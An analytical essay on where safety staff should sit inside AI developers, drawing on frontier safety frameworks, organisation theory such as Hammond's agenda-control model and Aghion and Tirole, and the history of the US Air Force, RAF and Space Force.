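# Where safety authority should sit inside organisations that deploy advanced AI

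## Safety functions in AI organisations and what it means to place them

A safety function is the group of people in an organisation whose job is to find, assess and reduce the dangers of its AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models employ such people, and much of their work concerns a few severe dangers: that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, that it could carry out large cyberattacks, or that its operators could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down. These companies also want to sell their models soon, so someone has to decide where to place the safety function. Its placement consists of how senior the safety staff are, whom they answer to, who pays for them, what they may decide and what it takes to remove them.

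### What safety staff do

Safety work in an AI company includes several different jobs. Safety researchers study how to make models follow human intentions and how to notice when they don't. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, to learn how much it could help an attacker. They also use red teams, people who act as adversaries and try to get the model to behave harmfully. Other staff build safeguards, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs and checks on customers' identities. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor how models behave in public use, act against users who break the rules and share what they learn with the research teams.

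Security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. They encrypt the weights, limit who can access them and screen employees. Assurance is the separate work of checking, for those in charge, whether colleagues did the safety work and whether it was effective. Internal audit is a permanent unit that does this checking for the board of directors.

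These trades often have separate heads. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists who may propose changes to it, including a Head of Safety Systems, a Head of Preparedness (the team that tests for severe dangers), a Chief Information Security Officer, a Chief Compliance Officer, the General Counsel and a committee of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) searched the published rules of twelve AI companies for one central unit that coordinates all the work on risk. They found none, though Nvidia came closest, with half marks. A company's "safety function" may therefore be five or six units, some well placed and some badly placed.

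### Frontier safety frameworks

The rules that Stelling and her colleagues read are frontier safety frameworks, in which developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publicly state which dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards follow and who decides. These frameworks usually centre on the if-then commitment described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which a developer commits to taking a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development.

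Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers have since built on them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they breach it, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a breach. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework.

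The companies still write the rules and can change them. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says in it that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

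### One model, from training to release

The easiest way to see how a framework works in practice is to follow a single model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is useful for this. METR, which evaluates AI models, drafted the document for an imaginary developer, working mainly from the European code and Californian law. METR offers it as an illustration of what compliance might look like, not as an ideal.

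Work on risk begins when the developer starts pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Evaluators run quick, partly automated tests each time the effective computing power used to train the model doubles. They can report that a capability is arriving early, and they can delay training if the framework requires protections before it continues. Late or thin testing is probably the most common way to bypass them, and it doesn't require anyone to overrule them. In an October 2024 entry in its public policy log, Anthropic (2026) admits to lapses of this sort. One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. It said that the three extra days had let testers refine their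 methods and produce better evaluations, and that the longer interval would spare them rushed work. A longer interval also lets a model develop further between rounds of tests.

Post-training comes next, with further rounds of training that turn the raw model into a usable assistant or agent. In METR's draft, the evaluators test the model again after each round, and also before new teams inside the company get access, before the model receives new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations.

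That last step is already a release decision, since the company is putting the model to work. It is likely the easiest one to take without safety staff, because there is no launch date and no customers are waiting. Public disclosure also tends to come late. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain kinds of risk that are significantly greater than those it has already analysed publicly. By then the model may have been in use for weeks. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

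The developer carries out its full assessment before the public release. Evaluators document what the model can do, safeguards staff document the protections, and an officer or committee reviews both. This is the most formal chance for safety staff to speak, and they can delay the release by asking for more tests or stronger safeguards. Executives then decide. They may reject the advice, and at OpenAI they may decide without the advisory group's participation.

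After release, staff monitor use and respond to incidents. Under METR's draft, they also repeat the full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception covers a model that the developer considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Whoever makes that classification can exempt a model from a full assessment, and this power would hardly show on an organisation chart.

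### The five parts of placement

Rank is the seniority of the function's head, which largely determines which meetings that person attends. The reporting line is the chain of superiors who direct the unit, set its pay and decide whether to pass on what it reports. Some heads of safety have two such lines (dual reporting), usually one to the chief executive and one to a board committee. Budget includes money, staff and, in AI, computing power, which evaluators need to test large models. The source of the budget matters as much as its size, and a protected budget is one that the units under scrutiny cannot take away. Decision rights range from the right to be consulted to a veto, which is the power to stop a decision. Protection from removal is how hard it is to dismiss the head or dissolve the unit.

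It is tempting to treat these as one quantity, "how seriously the company takes safety". They come apart too easily for that. A chief safety officer can sit beside the chief executive and have two assistants and no computing power. A research team of two hundred can publish excellent work and have nobody in the room when executives choose a launch date. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published frameworks on several features that bear on placement, and three of the companies look like this:

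| Company | Executive risk officer | Advisory committee on risk | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 25% | 90% | 0% |

Anthropic relied mainly on one officer, OpenAI on two committees, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, on its board, so a single ranking of the three would make little sense. The scores rate what companies had written down by late 2025, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

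Protection from removal is the part of a safety role that companies most readily leave out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions and oversees whether safety work gets sufficient resources, but the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not set a term of office or limit who may dismiss the officer. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a similar gap at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group had a defined job and a route to the board, but the company's leadership appointed its members, membership rotated every year, and the rules contained no protection against dismissal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended for information on people the chief executive had picked.

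### Three lines

Banks and other large firms have a standard vocabulary for dividing responsibility for risk, called the three lines model (formerly the "three lines of defence"), which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains. People in first-line roles deliver the product and own its risks. Those in second-line roles bring specialist knowledge of risk, and they support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and answers to the board. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and meets the auditor without managers present.

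In an AI company, the first line would be the teams that train models and turn them into products. Evaluators and policy staff would mostly be in the second line. The third line, internal audit, is largely missing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for it, and Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers should create one.

The three lines model fits safety staff only roughly, because many of them do both first-line and second-line work. An engineer who builds a filter, for example, is building part of the product, which is first-line work. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's officer belongs to, since the officer both approves deployments and oversees compliance. The IIA allows such combinations and treats the lines as roles that need not match departments. But it says second-line staff are "never fully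 independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because their advice feeds into management's decisions, and that auditors stay independent by taking no management decisions. A safety unit that can approve releases therefore cannot give the board an impartial opinion on whether its approvals were sound, so someone else has to provide one.

### Formal and real authority

Formal decision rights can also give a misleading picture of who controls a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior has the right to choose, but who has real authority depends on who is informed. If the superior knows enough to judge the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If she does not,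 and the subordinate does, she does best to approve his proposal, because she might pick something worse on her own.

The superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior makes the real choice with probability E, the subordinate makes it with probability (1 − E) × e, and otherwise nothing happens. If a busy superior has E = 0.2 and a diligent subordinate has e = 0.9, the superior controls 20% of decisions and the subordinate controls 72%, although the superior holds all of the formal authority. Overload and urgency shift more control to the subordinate, because both leave the superior less time to become informed.

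The result depends on the superior and her subordinate having roughly similar aims. If she thinks his aims are far from her own, she has less reason to approve his proposals without checking them.

A board committee with full authority to stop a launch may still approve whatever the product team proposes if that team is its only source of information. A testing team with no decision rights can, in practice, determine whether the launch goes ahead when executives trust its results and have no time to check them.

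### Developers and users

The discussion so far has assumed that the organisation is a developer, which trains the model and can change, delay or withhold it. Most organisations that run advanced AI did not build it. A hospital or ministry that licenses a model makes its own release decision when it chooses whether to use the model, for which tasks, with what access to its files and under whose supervision. It usually has no say over training and sees much less of the test evidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers, cloud providers and hosting platforms have different opportunities to manage risk and share little information with one another. A head of safety at a user organisation might therefore have high rank and a firm veto but know too little to use them. Developers are also users, since they run their own models internally, often before anyone else does.

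In both kinds of organisation, the placement of safety staff matters if it changes what the organisation does when they have evidence that a model is dangerous. A fair test would compare two companies with the same safety staff and the same evidence that differ only in where those staff sit. Leaders who already worry about danger may be the ones who give safety staff high rank and a veto, so a careful company with a well-placed safety function proves little by itself about the effect of placement.

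## Why position in a hierarchy can change decisions

Nobody seems to have compared two AI companies that differ only in where their safety staff sit, so the case that placement matters rests on theory and on evidence from governments. Most of it comes from a line of research called bureaucratic politics, which political scientists developed to explain why governments sometimes do things that none of their leaders seem to have wanted.

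The argument is that units inside an organisation defend their own missions, and their superiors know mostly what the units tell them. The way an organisation groups its units therefore affects what it does, even when nobody in it changes their mind.

### Missions and messages

Graham Allison gave the best-known version of this argument in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways: as the choice of a single rational government, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. In his account, President Kennedy asked about a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles, and the Air Force answered from its existing plans, which called for a much larger attack. Civilian analysts later found the limited strike more workable than the Air Force had suggested, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval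 blockade. Kennedy had the final say, but military planners had already determined many of his options. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) quotes Allison on each organisation's interest in "controlling, rather than presenting, choices", for instance by setting one real option between two extremes.

Morton Halperin argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that every organisation has an "essence", the dominant group's view of what its main job is. He argued that members fight for the money and freedom to do that job and care much less about other work. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) similarly describes agencies guarding their territory and putting less energy into tasks outside their core mission. On this view, safety testing inside a product division would tend to get only the effort left over from launching products.

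People may favour their own department's concerns because they know them best, without any selfish motive. *Why Not a Space Force?* (Parker, 2019) quotes Samuel Huntington's observation that a military officer stresses the needs and forces he knows best, and so becomes "a spokesman for a particular service or branch". A product manager who has spent a year with customers knows in detail how a delay would harm them, but may have only a vague idea of how the model could help someone trying to make a pathogen. Safety staff are likely to know more about that risk and less about how a delay would affect customers.

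Units within an organisation do not always want more power. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Harnly (2024) studied three disputes between the president and Congress over Air Force policy and found an instance where the Air Force preferred less freedom in carrying out a policy. Safety staff might likewise prefer to leave an unpopular decision to someone else.

The claim about what superiors see comes mainly from the economist Anthony Downs. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he argued that officials report to their superiors what favours them and their policies, and leave out much of the rest. Even an honest manager has to summarise, and the losses compound. If three managers in a chain each pass on half of what they receive, the person at the top gets an eighth. Downs also noted that superiors counter this by keeping several sources, discounting what they hear from people with a known bias and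 sometimes bypassing middle managers.

Safety warnings can get lost even in a company where everyone wants to avoid a disaster, though rivalry makes this worse. Bendor and Hammond point out that people who share all their goals and reason perfectly still have a hard problem if each sees a different part of the situation through noisy signals. They have to work out who should tell what to whom.

### The organisation chart as an agenda

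Thomas Hammond made the argument precise in *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics* (1986). Scholars of legislatures already knew that whoever sets the order of votes can affect which proposal wins, even if no member changes a vote. Hammond argued that an organisation chart has the same effect in a bureaucracy. Units make proposals, their manager picks one and sends it up, and the next manager compares it with proposals from other branches. An option rejected at a low level is therefore never compared with options from elsewhere in the organisation.

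Suppose an AI company is deciding what to do with a new model. The product team proposes releasing it now (N), the research team proposes a restricted release to selected customers (R), and the safety team proposes a delay (D). The chief executive ranks the options D, N, R from best to worst, perhaps because she thinks a restricted release would carry most of the risk of releasing now but bring in little of the revenue. The head of research ranks them R, N, D.

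Suppose Safety sits under Research. The research head compares R with D, prefers R and sends it to the chief executive. She chooses between N from Product and R from Research, and picks N. If Safety reports to her directly, she sees all three options and picks D. The staff and their opinions are the same in both cases, but in the first the company immediately releases a model that its chief executive would rather have held back.

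The research head forwards R whether or not he thinks strategically. Even if he foresees that R will lose to N, his only alternative is to forward D, his least preferred option, which the chief executive would accept.

Moving Safety is only one way to change the outcome. The table below adds two other arrangements and a second chief executive, who ranks the options N, R, D. It assumes that the head of product ranks N first.

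| Who reports to whom | Options that reach the chief executive | Result if she ranks D, N, R | Result if she ranks N, R, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three units report to her | N, R, D | D | N |
| Safety reports to the research head | N, R | N | N |
| Safety reports to the product head | N, R | N | N |
| Product reports to the research head | R, D | D | R |

In the last row, the research head filters out Product's proposal instead of Safety's, and a chief executive who wants to release immediately ends up with a restricted release. So grouping can also make a company more cautious than its leader would like.

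Hammond and Paul Thomas argued in *The Impossibility of a Neutral Hierarchy* (1989) that it is generally impossible to design an organisation chart that favours nobody. Once managers below the top compare some of the options, there will be some set of opinions for which a different grouping would have changed the decision. If all three units report to the chief executive, she always gets what she wants, but only because she makes every comparison herself. She can do that for a flagship model but not for every new tool, customer and internal use, so at some point she has to let other people narrow the options.

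She could also hear from Safety without moving it, if the company required the research head to send her Safety's recommendation alongside his own. She would then see all three options. The weakness is that he would still set the pay and promotions of the people writing Safety's recommendation.

Parker, an Air Force colonel writing to caution readers about the plan for a Space Force, describes a real case that resembles the example. A decade before Congress set up US Special Operations Command in 1987, Eliot Cohen wrote that the regular defence bureaucracy could mostly be relied on to "squelch overeager elite units". The new command's four-star head reported directly to the top of the government, and leaders have used special forces more often since then. Their use also rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which would probably have increased it however the command was organised,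 so the case is only weak evidence for Hammond's argument.

Parker tells the story as a warning that advice given outside the chain of command bypasses people who might have fitted it into a wider strategy. The same worry applies to safety. A research head who blocks a proposal to delay may be keeping a real danger from the chief executive, or he may be stopping a false alarm that would have wasted the chief executive's time. Hammond's model shows that he has influence, but not whether he uses it well.

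### A chief executive who wants to release

The second chief executive, who ranks N first, picks N wherever Safety sits. Product's proposal reaches her in either case, and hearing from Safety directly only tells her about an option she ranks lower. Safety could change the result only with a veto. If it can block only an immediate release, she chooses R. To get a delay, Safety must be able to block both kinds of release.

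The chief executive can rank the three options in six ways. If the research head's opinions are as above, moving Safety from Research to the top changes the outcome only for the two rankings that put D first. A better reporting line therefore helps Safety when the chief executive would side with it if asked, but does little when she has already heard its argument and rejected it.

This benefit is narrower than advocates of high placement might hope, but probably broader than it looks, because people's rankings depend on what they know. A chief executive may rank N first on Monday and D first on Tuesday, after reading that the model helped a tester plan a cyberattack. If the research head withholds that result, she goes on ranking N first, and an outside observer would conclude that she never wanted a delay. Placement makes a difference unless she would release the model even after seeing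 all the evidence.

### Who bothers to find out

If the chief executive learns about danger only from safety tests that the research head supervises, the research head has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over most of her decisions about it.

The model also explains how much effort people put into becoming informed. Let E again be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate gains an amount b if his own proposal goes through, but his knowledge only counts when the superior is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. Suppose that reaching a probability e costs him b × e²/2 in effort. He then chooses e to make

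(1 − E) × e × b − b × e²/2

as large as possible, and the answer is e = 1 − E. The more the superior knows, the less the subordinate tries.

With E = 0.2, the subordinate picks e = 0.8, and nobody is informed in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2). If the superior supervises more closely and reaches E = 0.6, the subordinate drops to e = 0.4, and the share of cases in which nobody is informed rises to 24% (0.4 × 0.6). The increase depends on the assumed cost of effort and on the values of E, but the fall in the subordinate's effort is a general feature of the model.

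Safety evaluators have less reason to spend a month on a difficult test if they expect a research head who always thinks he knows better to override them. Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to give the subordinate the formal right to decide. The subordinate then investigates more thoroughly because his findings affect the decision, but the superior loses control when the two disagree. This is a reason to give a safety team some decision rights even if it would rarely use them to stop anything.

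Subordinates may also weaken or drop proposals they expect to be rejected. Bach, in *Bureaucracies and policy ideas*, notes that civil servants have room to define problems and work out alternatives, but have to anticipate that politicians must eventually endorse the result. Safety staff who are sure that the research head will never forward a proposal to delay may stop writing them. The company could then truthfully report that it had never overruled its safety team, but this would be poor evidence that the team had influence.

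### Layers slow messages down

Hammond's managers block options outright, but managers can also slow a message down. In the best-known statistical work on this, *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, Carpenter (1996) studied how presidents and congressional committees control regulators through agency budgets. A budget cut might reduce inspections because the agency can no longer afford them, or because it signals that the politicians want fewer. Carpenter built a probabilistic model of a layered agency that learns from budget changes over time, and tested it on federal regulation.

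Carpenter found that politicians influenced agencies through budget signals rather than the total amount of money. He also found that hierarchy made agencies slower to respond, which weakened the budget as a tool of control. Executive-branch agencies responded more strongly to budget signals after 1970, which he attributes to reforms of executive oversight.

A simple calculation, separate from Carpenter's model, shows why layers of management would cause delay. Suppose each manager is sensibly wary of overreacting, since a lot of news turns out to be noise, and each month moves his view only halfway towards what he hears from the level next to him. When the news changes for good, the first manager in the chain has moved halfway towards it after one month, the second after two and the third after three.

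The messages Carpenter studied were about money and passed down from politicians to regulators. Safety warnings travel up a hierarchy and are often in writing, so his estimates cannot simply be applied to them. But the mechanism seems likely to work in both directions, and a warning that takes six weeks to pass up through Research is of little use if the model goes on sale in four. The change after 1970 also suggests that leaders can get a stronger response by reforming oversight, without necessarily removing layers.

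### Leaders who know about the problem

In an early critique of Allison, *Are Bureaucracies Important? (Or Allison Wonderland)* (1972), Stephen Krasner argued that Allison had overlooked the president's power. A president chooses the heads of departments, decides who gets to see him and can step into any matter he cares about. Bureaucracies get their own way mainly on questions he ignores, and what he ignores depends on his values. Krasner also thought the theory was politically harmful because it gives leaders an excuse for their own decisions.

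Applied to an AI company, the objection is that a chief executive who wants to know what the safety team thinks can ask them. Experiments on agenda control lend this some support. The economist William Niskanen had assumed that a bureau with sole control of the agenda could impose its favourite among the options the legislature preferred to the status quo. Eavey and Miller's *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* tested this in the laboratory and found that controlling the agenda gave influence, but that the voters were not passive and the outcome looked more like bargaining. The research head in the example would probably also have influence without full control, because a chief executive who notices that the research head never forwards a proposal to delay will start to wonder why.

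Still, the chief executive has to notice a decision and have time to question it. She will ask hard questions about a flagship release. She is much less likely to ask about an internal deployment, or about a new tool for a model that has been on sale for months, so the research head's judgement will usually stand in those cases. If Krasner is right about attention, reporting lines affect the many small decisions more than the few famous ones. This is a concern if a serious accident could begin with a small decision.

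Bendor and Hammond, the same Hammond who modelled the organisation chart as an agenda, criticise Allison on different grounds. They accept that structure matters, but argue that he left his assumptions unclear, drew conclusions that did not follow from them and misread parts of the research he relied on. They also thought that he and Halperin were probably wrong in 1972 to merge the models of routine and bargaining before working out the logic of each.

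One of their targets is the idea that organisations behave predictably because they follow simple rules. They give the example of a rule in which each decision depends only on the previous one:

next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

Starting from x = 0.4, the rule produces 0.888, then 0.368, then 0.8605, and continues to jump about as if at random. Many organisational rules have an if-then form with a vague "if", so an observer may know every rule and still be unable to say which one the organisation will apply. Frontier safety frameworks are largely made of such rules, including METR's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, so it also matters whom the person applying the rule answers to.

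Bendor and Hammond also dispute the view that organisations are slow and narrow in focus. A person can attend to one thing at a time, while an organisation can put many people to work on different parts of a problem. It can also be more reliable than any of its parts. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If two independent evaluation teams each have a 60% chance of spotting a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one spots it is 84%.

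That benefit depends on how the teams connect to the top. If both report to one manager who forwards half of the findings he receives, the chief executive hears about the danger 42% of the time (0.84 × 0.5). If each team has its own manager, and each manager independently forwards half, she hears about it 51% of the time (each route works with probability 0.3, and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51). This modest gain disappears if the two managers share the same prejudices. If the managers forwarded everything, she would hear about the danger 84% of the time.

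### Structure as a result of power

Terry Moe's chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), about where structures come from, raises an objection that is harder to answer. The student notes in Wikisum's *Moe* quote his main point: "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." People who fight over a policy also fight over the agency that will carry it out, and opponents who cannot stop the policy try to make the agency weak. Unions wanted the powers over workplace safety in one place, but the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave rule-writing to the Labor Department, research to another department and appeals to a separate commission.

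If Moe is right, a safety team's place on the organisation chart largely reflects how much power its allies had when the company drew it up. A chief executive worried about safety would then explain both the team's good position and the delayed releases, and giving another company's head of safety the same position might achieve nothing. Formal authority may also fail once powerful people dislike its effects. Caputo recounts that OpenAI's board used its formal right to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and that board was replaced.

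Yet Moe's argument depends on structure having effects. Unions and employers would not have fought over which department got which powers if it made no difference to workplaces. *Agency Design and Political Control* reports, with some scepticism ("or so the argument goes"), that the standard view in American law and political science is that lawmakers control agencies by choosing their structure. So power may often work through structure. A chief executive who cares about safety this year may give the safety team a good position in the hierarchy partly so that its warnings still arrive next year, when she is busy or has been replaced.

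Moe does undermine attempts to estimate the size of the effect by simply comparing companies, because their leaders differ too. *The Organizational Basis for Public Governance* sensibly claims only that its organisational model identifies factors that systematically bias decisions, not that it explains everything that happens in government. It also notes that people can change these factors deliberately and relatively easily, which is a good reason to study them even if personalities and politics matter more.

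### From agencies to companies

Almost all of the evidence so far concerns governments, and an AI company is not a government department. Miller and Moe list the ways bureaus differ from firms in Niskanen's theory: bureaucrats try to maximise their budgets rather than profits, bureaus are typically funded by a lump sum from the legislature rather than by sales, and they have an effective monopoly on information about what their work really costs.

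An AI company is clearly a firm by these standards, but its safety team looks a lot like a bureau. The team gets its budget from senior management, has nothing to sell, and knows better than anyone else how much testing a model needs. Findings about agencies, including the unflattering ones, may therefore apply better to the safety team than to the company as a whole. Executives, like legislators dealing with bureaus, have some reason to suspect that the team will ask for more staff and time than the danger justifies.

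The theory, at least, applies beyond government. Aghion and Tirole wrote about organisations in general, and economists who study firms have reached related conclusions. Casson (1994), in *Why are Firms Hierarchical?*, argues that control by a superior arises naturally only when she has decisive information and her subordinate does not. Otherwise, a firm may still impose control to reduce communication. A release decision seems to be such a case. Evaluators know most about the danger and product staff know most about demand. The chief executive has the last word because someone must, and she depends on what both groups tell her.

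*On the Design of Hierarchies* (Hart and Moore, 2005) describes a firm in which every asset has a chain of command. The most senior person with an idea for using the asset decides, so a junior person decides only when nobody above has an idea. If the asset is a finished AI model and the research head has a plan for it nine times out of ten, a safety team below the research head will decide how it is used at most one time in ten. Neither Casson nor Hart and Moore were writing about safety, and their work is theoretical, but nothing in it suggests that firms escape the problem.

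A chief executive can often move a team in an afternoon, while a president cannot freely reorganise an agency because Congress writes much of its structure into law. Krasner's and Moe's objections are therefore stronger in a company than in the governments they had in mind, because the person at the top has more control over both the organisation's structure and its decisions.

Competition would punish companies whose structures hide bad news only where that news eventually costs them money, and many of the harms at issue would fall on outsiders. Firms are also slower to improve than people tend to assume. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) begins its list of lessons from organisation theory for intelligence agencies by noting that adopting new practices is difficult "even for firms". After a company changes its reporting lines, managers may still consult the same people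 as before.

### Telling cause from effect

The most useful evidence would come from safety teams whose position changed for reasons unrelated to their leaders' views. A new law might require every large developer to have its head of safety report to the board, or a merger might push a team two levels down because the buyer's structure had no equivalent post. If decisions changed afterwards, Moe's explanation would be less convincing, since the people in charge hadn't chosen the move. If instead a new chief executive kept the existing structure and releases became much more or less cautious, that would count in favour of Krasner.

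Researchers could also test Hammond's theory by checking where a change shows up. Suppose a company's safety department used to report to the head of research and now reports to the chief executive. The chief executive had always reviewed flagship releases in person and heard the department's warnings about them, but warnings about smaller releases had stopped with the head of research. If the reporting line matters, delays should become more common mainly for smaller releases, whereas if she has only become more worried about danger, they should become more common for both kinds.

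As an invented example, the company might have delayed 10% of each kind of release before the move, then 14% of flagship releases and 30% of smaller ones after it. If growing worry would have affected both kinds equally, it explains 4 percentage points of the increase for smaller releases, and the remaining 16 are a rough estimate of the move's effect. That assumption is debatable, because a chief executive may worry about flagship models in particular. Even so, this is much better than comparing a cautious company with a reckless one.

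Such a study would need a dated record, for each release, of what Safety recommended, what the research head sent up and what the chief executive decided. Researchers could then count how often a recommendation to delay never reached the chief executive, and how often she rejected one that did. Safety would have to write down its recommendation before talking to the research head, or the record would miss proposals that staff had already abandoned as hopeless.

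## Separation: what new air and space services gained and lost

The most drastic way to change a unit's position is to take it out of its parent organisation. After separation, the unit has its own chief, who ranks equal to his former superior and argues for money directly. Autonomy is a smaller change. An autonomous unit chooses its own methods and runs its own training and staffing, but it still has to seek money through its old superiors.

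Armed forces have tried both keeping new work inside an older service and giving it a service of its own. Military aircraft and satellites each began as a sideline of an older service, and their advocates complained that commanders with another job to do would never give the new work enough money or thought. A safety team inside a product division could make the same complaint.

### The American air force, 1926 to 1947

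*Creating a New Military Service* (Hyland, 2019) traces forty years of argument about where the US Army's aviators belonged. Their loudest advocate, Billy Mitchell, had commanded American air units in France in the First World War. In the 1920s he gave three reasons why aviation should leave the Army. First, ground commanders divided aircraft among their own formations, while airmen wanted to mass them against one target. Second, generals and admirals saw aviation as support for their own forces, so they would always rank it low in their budgets. Third, airmen needed their own training and personnel systems.

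The aviators won autonomy in stages. In 1926 Congress renamed their branch the Air Corps and gave it more seats on the Army's staff, but ground commanders kept control of the combat units. In 1935 the Army put those units under a single airman. In the first half of 1941, members of Congress introduced 15 bills to take aviation away from the War Department, and the Army responded by creating the Army Air Forces under General Henry Arnold. From March 1942 Arnold was responsible for organising and training the air forces and buying their aircraft. He also sat on the Joint Chiefs of Staff beside George Marshall, who was officially his superior. A 1943 Army manual described land and air power as "coequal and interdependent".

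Hyland concludes that the United States had an independent air force in all but name by 1942. Arnold opposed full separation at the time, and told Congress so, because he thought arguing about it would distract from preparing for war.

The airmen still wanted to leave the Army after the war, partly because their autonomy was temporary. President Roosevelt had reorganised the Army under emergency powers that would lapse six months after the war, and the old structure would then return. The other reason was that they expected to compete with the Army's traditional programmes for a shrinking peacetime budget, after a war in which Congress had paid for almost anything. Congressman John McCormack argued in 1947 that airmen would find it easier to "sell the case of air" to Congress with their own service. In Hyland's view, this was the one benefit that autonomy inside the Army could not easily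 provide.

Congress made the Air Force a separate service in the National Security Act of July 1947. Hyland finds five conditions that were all present for the first time that year. He finds none of them in 2001, when a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld advised Congress against a separate service for space.

| Condition | 1947 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent success in combat | The Second World War, ending with the atomic bombs | Satellites had helped other forces in the Gulf War, ten years earlier |
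| An autonomous organisation ready to leave | The Army Air Forces, with experienced leaders and staff | Space units whose leaders often had little experience of space |
| Support from the parent service | Army leaders in favour | Air Force leaders fought to keep the space mission |
| Support from the president | Truman sent Congress a draft bill | Neither Clinton nor Bush took a position |
| A wider reorganisation under way | Congress was rebuilding the whole defence establishment | None |

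The second condition takes the longest to meet. The aviators had run their own school since 1920, and by the end of the Second World War all three of their four-star generals and 11 of their 13 three-star generals had attended it. The Air Force opened a school of space tactics after the Gulf War and merged it into its air weapons school two years later. The Rumsfeld commission thought a new space service would have too few qualified people, and too little money and too few missions to justify the cost of another headquarters.

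Hyland's list describes 1947 well but works less well as a set of requirements. In his 2016 study, he suggested that an independent space service might need another complete overhaul of the defence establishment. Congress created one in December 2019 without such an overhaul, and without a war having been won in space. President Trump's support was the most obvious change since 2001. Hyland says it may be impossible to know which of his conditions were necessary, and comparing one success with one failure can't settle the question when the two differ in five ways.

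### The Royal Air Force and the Navy's aircraft

Britain separated its air force much earlier. On 1 April 1918, the year after German bombers attacked London, the government merged the Army's Royal Flying Corps and the Royal Naval Air Service into the Royal Air Force (RAF). The merger went further than the American law of 1947, which let the US Navy keep its own aviation. The Royal Navy kept its aircraft carriers, but for most of the next two decades the RAF was responsible for the aircraft that flew from them.

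The RAF had priorities other than carrier aircraft. Between the wars it preferred offensive bombing, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Later in the 1930s it also needed fighters to defend Britain, and carrier aircraft helped with neither. In 1937 the government decided to return carrier aviation to the Admiralty, the Navy's headquarters, which took full control in May 1939, less than four months before the war. The Royal Navy's main torpedo bomber was then still a biplane, the Fairey Swordfish, while the American and Japanese navies had monoplane torpedo bombers.

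Separation was one of several causes. Money was short for all three British services until the mid-1930s, and many admirals cared more about battleships than aircraft. The Swordfish also proved useful, and in November 1940 a small force of them put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. Still, while separation had rescued one neglected mission, it had left the Navy's aviators in the position that Mitchell complained about, this time with airmen as the indifferent superiors.

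### The Space Force, separate in name

The US Air Force also came to neglect a secondary mission of its own, military space operations. By 1988 it controlled three quarters of the military space budget. Senator Bob Smith accused it of treating satellites merely as a way to improve airpower, and compared its leaders to the Army officers who had once seen aircraft as support for the ground forces.

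The Space Force, which Congress created in 2019, falls between autonomy and separation. It has its own chief, who sits on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but it belongs to the Department of the Air Force. *Enough Space Control to Rule the Air* (Oboho, 2020) compares its position to that of the Marine Corps within the Department of the Navy. The services also have less authority than they did in 1947, because since a 1986 reform they have recruited, trained and equipped forces while joint commanders direct them in operations.

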